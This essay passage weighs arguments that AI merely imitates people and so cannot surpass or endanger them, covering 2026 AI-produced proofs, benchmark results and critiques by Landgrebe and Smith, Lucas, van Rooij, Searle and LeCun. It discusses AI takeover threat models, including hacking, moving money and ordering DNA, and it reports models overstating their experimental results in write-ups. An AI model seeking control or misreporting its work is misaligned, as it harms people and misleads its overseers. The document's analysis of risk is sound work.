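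One of them concerns two almost identical calculations. Take a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. In a larger square table, each product multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds up all the possible products, and the determinant does the same after giving half of them a minus sign. A table with 13 rows and 13 columns has more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) points out.

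The determinant has a shortcut, which schools and universities teach as Gaussian elimination. It needs fewer than 13³ = 2,197 multiplications and divisions for that table. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Mathematicians write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the calculations that take a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP includes all of VP as well as the permanent. A proof must rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

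Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) relates in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A shortcut of the kind Valiant had in mind would take at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k, which is the same as 2^(k × log n). Now (log n)^(4/3) equals log n times (log n)^(1/3), and as n grows, c × (log n)^(1/3) eventually exceeds any fixed k. No such shortcut can therefore exist. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more than either bound, so the true cost of the permanent remains unknown.

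People seem to have contributed little to the argument itself. Anthropic's paper names an internal research version of Claude as its author, and according to NDTV, the company said in its notes at the time of release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. A program called Lean had checked it instead. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program called the kernel does this checking, and that programmers have written several versions of it in different languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

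An internal Claude model also produced the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic released on 2 December. When a globe spins, almost every point moves, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar must hold in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. The question was whether every bounded linear operator (a rule for moving points that respects addition and scaling, and stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor) maps some closed subspace, other than the single point zero and the whole space, into itself.

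Claude built an operator with no such part. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes how the construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, where repeating the operator often enough sends everything to zero, and uses small disturbances to reach an infinite-dimensional limit. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the Lean version, and that the formal statement concerns the right kind of space.

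The Riemann hypothesis needed more human help. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if the hypothesis is true, such errors are at most about the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 here, multiplied by a slowly growing factor.

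Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge says he chose the approach. He had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler setting and steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he does not yet understand every part of the result. The first version ran to about 17 million lines of Lean code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines within a week.

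### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Someone who believes an imitation cannot surpass its original could argue that these proofs only rearrange what mathematicians already knew, and there is some support for this. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof relies partly on diagonalization, a technique he surveyed in 2000 and that Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis combines many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. But no mathematician had managed to combine scattered knowledge at that level.

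Other proofs look less familiar. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, spent much of her career on the unique games conjecture, which says that for a large family of problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. OpenAI's October release included a proof. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information, and compares its construction to something alien. She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. In November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI generated the main ideas entirely, and that they then verified and simplified them.

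The successes are also selected from many more attempts. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. This makes it unreliable at mathematics by one measure, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that an imitation cannot surpass its sources on anything.

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how far AI's ability to find proofs will go. The largest open question in their field is whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he failed to foresee AI finding proofs, but he still believes this question needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A month later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity,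 2026), he compares setting language models to work on it with getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now feels, for the first time, that a proof is not far off. Fortnow's prediction is one of the few claims about AI's remaining limits that a single result could disprove.

### Research and paid work

AI has done less well at inventing better ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Two of the models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve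 the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

The experiment covers one method and a handful of models, so it can't establish a general limit. It does show that a measurable goal is not always enough. A model can test a training method by trying it, much as AlphaGo Zero tested moves by playing them. But each trial takes time and costs money, and thousands of dollars pay for far fewer than 4.9 million trials.

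Results on freelance work, which Christiano also cites, have improved quickly from a very low start. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best agent still failed on nearly three in five projects, in the same month that other AI systems were settling problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

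ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar situation. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra reached 100%. These scores would be hard to explain if AI systems were generally unable to handle new situations, although the 30-point gap between Astra's two results shows how much can depend on the software around a model.

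### LeCun's exception and automatic checking

LeCun made his remark about AI replaying human knowledge six days after OpenAI's October release, and he exempted mathematics and software from it. By exempting them, he gives up the claim that training on human text prevents AI from going beyond human knowledge in general, because that limit would apply to mathematics too. His remaining claim covers every other field, and he bases it on AI's poor grasp of the physical world. Park reports that LeCun said in Seoul that robots should be able to carry out actions nobody trained them for.

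A better explanation for the exception may be that computers can check many answers in mathematics and software with little computation, both during training and after a model produces a result. The effect on reliability is visible in mathematics, where Aaronson noted on 20 November that none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. However, Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving or whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning.

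The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Grant Sanderson* that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field, but he doubts that science in general offers such checks. His example is the idea that the Earth circles the Sun. In *Michael Nielsen*, Patel recounts that Aristarchus proposed it in the third century BC and that Athenians rejected it because it implied that the stars should appear to shift over the year. They do, but astronomers first measured the shift in 1838. Patel adds in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's version predicted the planets less accurately than the older theory it eventually replaced. A training procedure that rewarded accurate predictions would therefore have favoured the wrong theory. Human scientists nevertheless make progress faster than such tests allow, using forms of judgement that Patel thinks we can't yet describe well enough to turn into a score.

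Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same pattern. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, he writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that the models it tested were not yet very good at inventing new training methods.

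Some results can therefore be checked much faster than others. A game of Go has a result in minutes, an AI training experiment may take days, and one theory of the heavens took two thousand years to check. People can also do the checking. They judge whether freelance work is good enough, and the best AI score on such work still rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. People can often recognise a good design or a clear explanation that they could not have produced, so training on their ratings can make a model somewhat better than the raters, but only while they can still tell good work from work that merely looks good.

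Whether AI systems could become capable of a takeover depends partly on which abilities it would require and how easily they could practise them. Breaking into a computer falls within software, the field LeCun exempts, and the attacker knows at once whether it has worked. Winning people's trust over several years would be much harder to learn by trial and error.

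## Proposed proofs that no machine can match the brain

Several writers believe they have proved that machines must fall short of people somewhere, and no list of AI's successes can refute such a proof. The most ambitious attempt is Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose to review it after searching for the best book-length argument against an imminent AI catastrophe. An older argument starts from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, and a newer one starts from the theory of how long computations take.

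### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make the same core argument in the 2022 and 2025 editions. They argue against the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intelligence, roughly as follows.

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. To engineer a machine as intelligent as a person, its builders would need a model that predicts the workings of the human mind and brain well enough to reproduce them.
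3. The human mind and brain form a complex system.
4. Mathematics cannot model a complex system that well.

Therefore no machine will equal human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. They call a nuclear reactor a logic system in normal operation, because equations predict its behaviour, and a complex system when it runs out of control. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the book's seven features of a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time. The parts are of many kinds, which affect one another in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. An outside supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases can differ from what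 happens to a single case over time.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the last feature with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss decides whether a player's money grows by half or shrinks by 40%. The average result of a round is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so across a huge number of players, the average holding grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

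Anyone who relied on the average would therefore misjudge nearly every player's prospects. But a few lines of arithmetic describe this gamble completely, so being non-ergodic does not alone make a process impossible to describe mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which follow no such regular rule.

They object to machine learning because a trained model can be relied on to do well only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples, in the same mix, and human life keeps producing new kinds of cases. Walid Saba (2022), in a sympathetic review of the book, gives the example of self-driving cars. Once there are many of them, they may change how traffic works, so that data collected earlier no longer fit. Success in training therefore does not guarantee success under new conditions, but the model may still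 succeed there, and people have no such guarantee either.

### Replies to Landgrebe and Smith

Rapaport contrasts the book with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing's proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith also claim a mathematical impossibility, but they derive no contradiction from the assumption that an intelligent machine exists. They argue that all known methods fail, and they rule out new ones only by citing the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

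In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith came closer to Rapaport's reading while answering a different objection, that a suitable computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. They replied that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain and for everything around it. They said they had never claimed that a complex system would be uncomputable if people knew these. They describe the models as unobtainable in practice but still maintain that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A practical obstacle is much weaker than an impossibility, and this one only blocks copying a brain particle by particle.

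They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow a single path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict the open world around it. But every person's life is also a single path, so a machine that reproduced one would be as intelligent as that person, even if it forecast everything else badly.

Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs an exact model of anybody. Human abilities vary, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Similarly, self-driving cars need to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but nobody has to prove mathematically that they will cause none. Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They think nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot masters a new situation. They attribute this to the limits of human mathematical ability, which they think almost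 certainly have a biological basis. If those limits are the obstacle, they need not apply to AI systems, which have begun to prove theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) distinguishes between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. No model can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but models can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might be able to build something with human-level intelligence even if they cannot predict what a particular person will decide. Simon compares this to a 1980s drum machine, which could not reproduce all the fine variations in a human drummer's timing but which musicians used to make real music.

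Simon also examines the argument that brains cannot be computers because people cope with complex systems, which a computer could do only with accurate models that do not exist. He replies that people do not master these systems either. They cannot tell whether it will rain at three o'clock on a given afternoon next month, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. They get by with rules of thumb, which a computer can also use. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument has this flaw but denied that the argument was theirs.

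Saba's main reservation is about the second premise, that builders need a model of what they build. A programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs, even though nobody may be able to predict what it will do. Similarly, developers of language models specify a network and a training procedure, then test the trained model to find out what it can do. Landgrebe and Smith would still call the result a logic system, because it amounts to a very long equation, but engineers can evidently build one without first modelling the abilities it will have. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, because the premise describes how people design bridges much better than how they train neural networks.

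The remaining dispute is over AI's rising test scores, which Landgrebe and Smith distrust, partly with good reason. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test that used private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the older one, though the new tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith grant that bad tests do not prove their thesis, but they predict that when test material is constantly renewed, machines will fail at whatever their training did not contain.

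Recent results have mostly gone against Landgrebe and Smith, both on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which come close to the kind of test they ask for, and on open mathematical problems, which had no known answers that could have leaked. Their earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argued that machine-learning models could not be extended to cope with human dialogue. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, but the claim concerned dialogue "in its full generality", so Landgrebe and Smith could still say that chatbots fall short.

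### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that minds differ from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and of rules exact enough for a machine to apply. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true if and only if F cannot prove it.

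Suppose F could prove G. F could then also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would be a contradiction. So if F is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it cannot prove G. G is true exactly when F cannot prove it, so G is true. Every consistent system of this kind therefore has at least one true sentence that it cannot prove.

Lucas's argument then needs only a few steps.

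1. Whatever a given machine can prove, some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

Therefore the mathematician is not that machine, and since F could be any consistent system, no machine can equal the mathematician.

Critics usually dispute the third premise. Gödel's reasoning establishes that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can usually prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms. But if F contains everything the mathematician could ever prove, they would have to know that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction, and nobody knows this about themselves. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the axioms on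 which Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, had tried to found arithmetic.

Turing gave a related reply before Lucas wrote. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes him as saying that the argument depends on a machine that makes no errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence." Neither a person nor a language model that makes a false claim and later corrects it is a consistent formal system in Lucas's sense.

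In a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), Penrose tried to close the gap by letting the mathematician reason from the supposition "I am F". F′ is F together with this supposition. A mathematician who trusts their own reasoning will conclude that F′ is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet the mathematician has just derived it from the supposition, so the supposition must be false. This version still requires the mathematician's trust to be justified. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) concedes that the simplest version of the argument does not work and attempts a further repair.

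### Learning human behaviour from examples

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the newest of these arguments. It accepts that the mind may be a kind of computation and examines how hard it would be to learn human-like behaviour from data. It describes a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real developer has. The engineer can repeatedly draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

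The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation drawn at random and A(s) is the program's response. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would fit, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as the length n of the situation's description increases, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This is a low standard, and the engineer doesn't have to meet it every time.

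Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the problem is intractable, which means that the time needed to solve it grows too fast with the size of the input for any computer to handle large cases. For an input of size 100, a task that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. They argue specifically that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would show that P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

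Their proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. A source produces strings of zeros and ones, each labelled yes or no. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. Suppose the engineer had a fast way to learn human-like behaviour. Someone could then feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". If the resulting program did better than chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they would not. The learning method would thus solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

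In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof replaces human behaviour with arbitrary strings. The proof requires a learning method that works on every source of examples a computer can efficiently sample, but Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on a single source, people, whose behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on arbitrary strings.

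Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw in the proof by replacing situations with photographs and behaviours with the names of the objects in them. The same proof would then imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done for years, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Networks succeed with photographs partly because their design suits the structure of natural images.

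A defender could reply that people can carry out algorithms that scramble information so thoroughly that no learner could recover the rule from the results, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that learning might become easier if the data included the intermediate steps. The defender would also have to show that the unlearnable part matters for intelligence. The theorem doesn't settle whether human behaviour as a whole is learnable. These points don't prove that it is, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim they do.

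### Whether the arguments reach takeover

Copying a brain exactly, matching every human ability and being able to overpower people are three different achievements. A proof that one of them is impossible may not rule out the others.

If van Rooij and colleagues were right, no machine could learn the full range of human behaviour from examples in any reasonable time. Their theorem would not rule out copying a brain another way, such as by scanning it. It also does not cover systems that learn by pursuing a score, as AlphaGo Zero did without any human games. They call near-future AI systems "decoys" for human cognition, but such a system could still be very good at breaking into computers.

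The argument from Gödel's theorem, if sound, would show that no machine can exactly copy a human mathematician, because machines would lack one human ability, recognising the truth of certain sentences they cannot prove. For a large language model, such a sentence would probably be too long for anyone to read. Simon points out that even if people do have this ability, dealing with the world might require only computation. Overpowering a government certainly doesn't seem to require the ability.

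Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out both an exact copy of a brain and a machine that matches every human ability. It also comes closest to ruling out takeover, because a machine that could never handle new situations would have trouble against people who kept changing their tactics. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that a narrow system can outdo people at a specific task, as AlphaGo did at Go, and they do not show that a collection of such abilities could never be enough for takeover. Rapaport remarks that a machine that failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world".

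Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts that AGI is impossible but argues that people still have something to fear. He questions whether ruling the world requires general intelligence, and suggests that the politicians of the past decade give reason to doubt it. He worries that people lose skills they hand over to machines, like the crew of a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995 after they trusted a faulty satellite navigation system for some thirty hours. He does not expect a robot uprising. Dependence on machines is not itself a takeover, but it could make one harder to reverse.

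Simon compares people's possible future with the position of chimpanzees today. Even if every computer is limited in how well it can cope with the world, some computers could still be better than people at gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have but computers can never have. Their reason, set out in *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith 2023), is again that a machine can emulate only what mathematics can model.

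At this point their case against takeover requires both the disputed premise about modelling, which concerns capability, and a premise about goals, that only something with a will could take control. A chess program has no will in their sense, but it still blocks its opponent's plans. The abstract of Thomson (2023), *Where this is no will there is no way*, an interview about the book, attributes the will behind AI to the people who make and use it. If so, an AI agent could get its goal from them and seek control to achieve it.

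## Whether danger requires understanding

On a less ambitious version of the imitation argument, AI is no threat because it handles words without understanding them. This version doesn't require proof of what machines can never do. "Understanding" can mean an inner grasp of meaning, as when a person consciously knows what the word "hamburger" refers to. It can also mean the ability to apply information reliably and correctly, even in new situations. A system might have one without the other, and only the second affects what it can do.

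### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers lack understanding is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one batch to another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would do only what he does, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

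The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more general argument that Searle gave in 1984.

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they respond to the shapes of symbols.
2. Human minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.

Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

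Searle accepted that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as one. He believed that the brain's biology does something a program alone cannot.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosopher David Cole replied that running the program might create a mind separate from the person who runs it. If someone asked the room "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not describe Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether the mind they do describe understands it.

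Other critics argued that a computer with cameras and arms could connect words with things, as a child does. Searle replied that the camera's signal would reach the man in the room as more digits. Others proposed a program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined the man operating water pipes and valves in the same pattern, and he thought it obvious that the plumbing would understand nothing. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland distrusted this kind of intuition. They pointed out that someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but that this does not refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

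### What the room could do

Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, he used the argument to dismiss the danger from AI. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the central passage. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill, but he considered it unrealistic that superintelligent computers would set out to destroy people on their own, because in his view they have no real beliefs, desires or motivations.

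Suppose the slips of paper leaving Searle's room go to a bank. One contains an account number, the right password and an order to transfer a million dollars. The bank sends the money, because it checks the symbols and not whether anyone in the room understood them. If another slip goes to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, the laboratory produces whatever sequence is written on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the room controls a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo. Searle would be innocent, because he follows his instructions without knowing about the destruction, but his innocence would not reduce the damage.

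The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If they are, the room can achieve anything that a Chinese speaker could achieve by writing, and inner grasp makes no difference to its power. A defender could object that no program without inner grasp would perform so well, but that is a prediction about dependable use, and researchers can test it.

Speed does affect how dangerous a system is. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one every five seconds, without sleeping, would take about 32,000 years to produce a single token, which is far too slow to complete a bank transaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system too slow to keep up with its surroundings is not intelligent in any practical sense. A computer can go through the same steps in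 a fraction of a second. On Searle's view it would still understand nothing, but it could work fast enough to empty a bank account.

Chess programs can already beat people without understanding the game. In 1948, Alan Turing wrote of a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions that a person could carry out without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols stood for moves in a game. Today's programs outplay every grandmaster. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Häggström describes how such a program tunes itself by playing against its earlier versions. It may come to favour positions with both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", a state that has the effects of a desire but involves no experience, so the opponent faces the same moves as if the program really had the desire.

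Häggström also points out that Searle admitted a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so such a computer could come to behave exactly as that person would. Searle could only object that the computer did not really want to wipe out humanity.

### Competence without comprehension

This reply to Searle is older than his argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He answered that the objection need not trouble us if a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. His comparison also applies to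 danger, since a submarine can sink a ship whether or not we say it swims.

Dennett called the general phenomenon "competence without comprehension". One of his examples is the termite mound, an elaborate structure that no termite planned or understands. He thought Darwin and Turing had made the same discovery in different fields: natural selection produces good designs without understanding them, and a computer does perfect arithmetic without understanding arithmetic. Dennett thought human comprehension was itself built from many such uncomprehending parts.

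Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to the danger from AI. In a reply to sceptics that MIRI quotes, he writes that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By high-quality he means expected to score well on the objective that people gave the system. If that objective depends on only some of the quantities the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. A system that cuts a factory's costs might drain a river for cooling water, because water is cheap and the objective doesn't include the survival of fish. The system has to predict how pumping will affect costs, but it doesn't have to understand what a river is.

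### Tacit knowledge

Most of today's sceptics go further than Searle and argue that AI's lack of understanding also makes it perform badly. R&D World reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025. He thinks people overrate them because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities. He gave examples of models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, or produced wiring diagrams that could kill someone who trusted them. His main claim, which he says he first made in 1998, is that such systems often perform poorly on kinds of things they weren't trained on.

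Marcus's favourite AI system is nevertheless AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules and which he calls fantastic. It is useless for anything else, and few people would say that it understands biology. A system can evidently be very powerful in one field while understanding little or nothing outside it.

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, offers an explanation for failures of the kind Marcus describes. Peter Denning, a computer scientist known for his early work on how operating systems manage memory, blames the field's troubles on two ideas he finds in Turing's 1950 paper: that intelligence can exist without a body, and that an imitation game can confirm it. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his case rests on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. He names five kinds:

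- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with one's surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning argues that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge because a computer can only process what has a physical encoding, and nobody knows how to encode such knowledge or even what to measure in the body to find it. His main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to build a database of common-sense facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says were still not enough to turn a program into an expert.

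Cyc's failure suggests that people cannot write common sense down as a list. But developers of neural networks don't need to, because training fits the weights to examples without anyone stating the rules. Few people could explain how they recognise a friend's face or tell which of two sentences sounds more natural, yet networks have learned to do both. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people cannot read. This makes it hard to argue that knowledge must be put into words before a machine can have it.

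He also shifts between the two meanings of understanding in his violin example. He says a robot might watch and imitate skilled players but could not grasp how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it concerns inner grasp, and the robot might still play well enough to move an audience.

### LeCun's falling pen

Yann LeCun's argument is about dependable use. In a BBC interview reported in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he stood a pen on its tip and asked what would happen if he let go. Even a small child knows the pen will fall, though nobody can say in which direction. LeCun said a language model would try to give a single prediction and probably get it wrong.

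A little arithmetic shows the problem he has in mind. Suppose the pen falls to the left (−1) or to the right (+1) with equal probability, and a network must predict one position *x*. If training penalises the square of the error, the average penalty is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

which is smallest at x = 0. The network therefore learns to predict that the pen will stay upright, the one outcome that never happens. A network that predicts video in this way produces a blur of all the possible futures.

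LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which his company AMI Labs is developing. It converts what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, then predicts only the summary. The summary might record that the pen has fallen but not which way it points. An agent with such a model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

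The example fits video prediction better than language models, which give a probability to every possible next token and can give "left" and "right" equal probabilities. LeCun's wider point is stronger. Describing a falling pen is much easier than catching one, and he says no robot yet understands the physical world even as well as a rat does. Alliancy reports that he cited this lack of physical understanding as a reason language models are far from the superior intelligence that could be dangerous. It would make it harder for AI to run power stations or repair machines without people. It is less of an obstacle to moving money or breaking into a computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without the kind of world model LeCun thinks AI needs.

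### Unfamiliar situations

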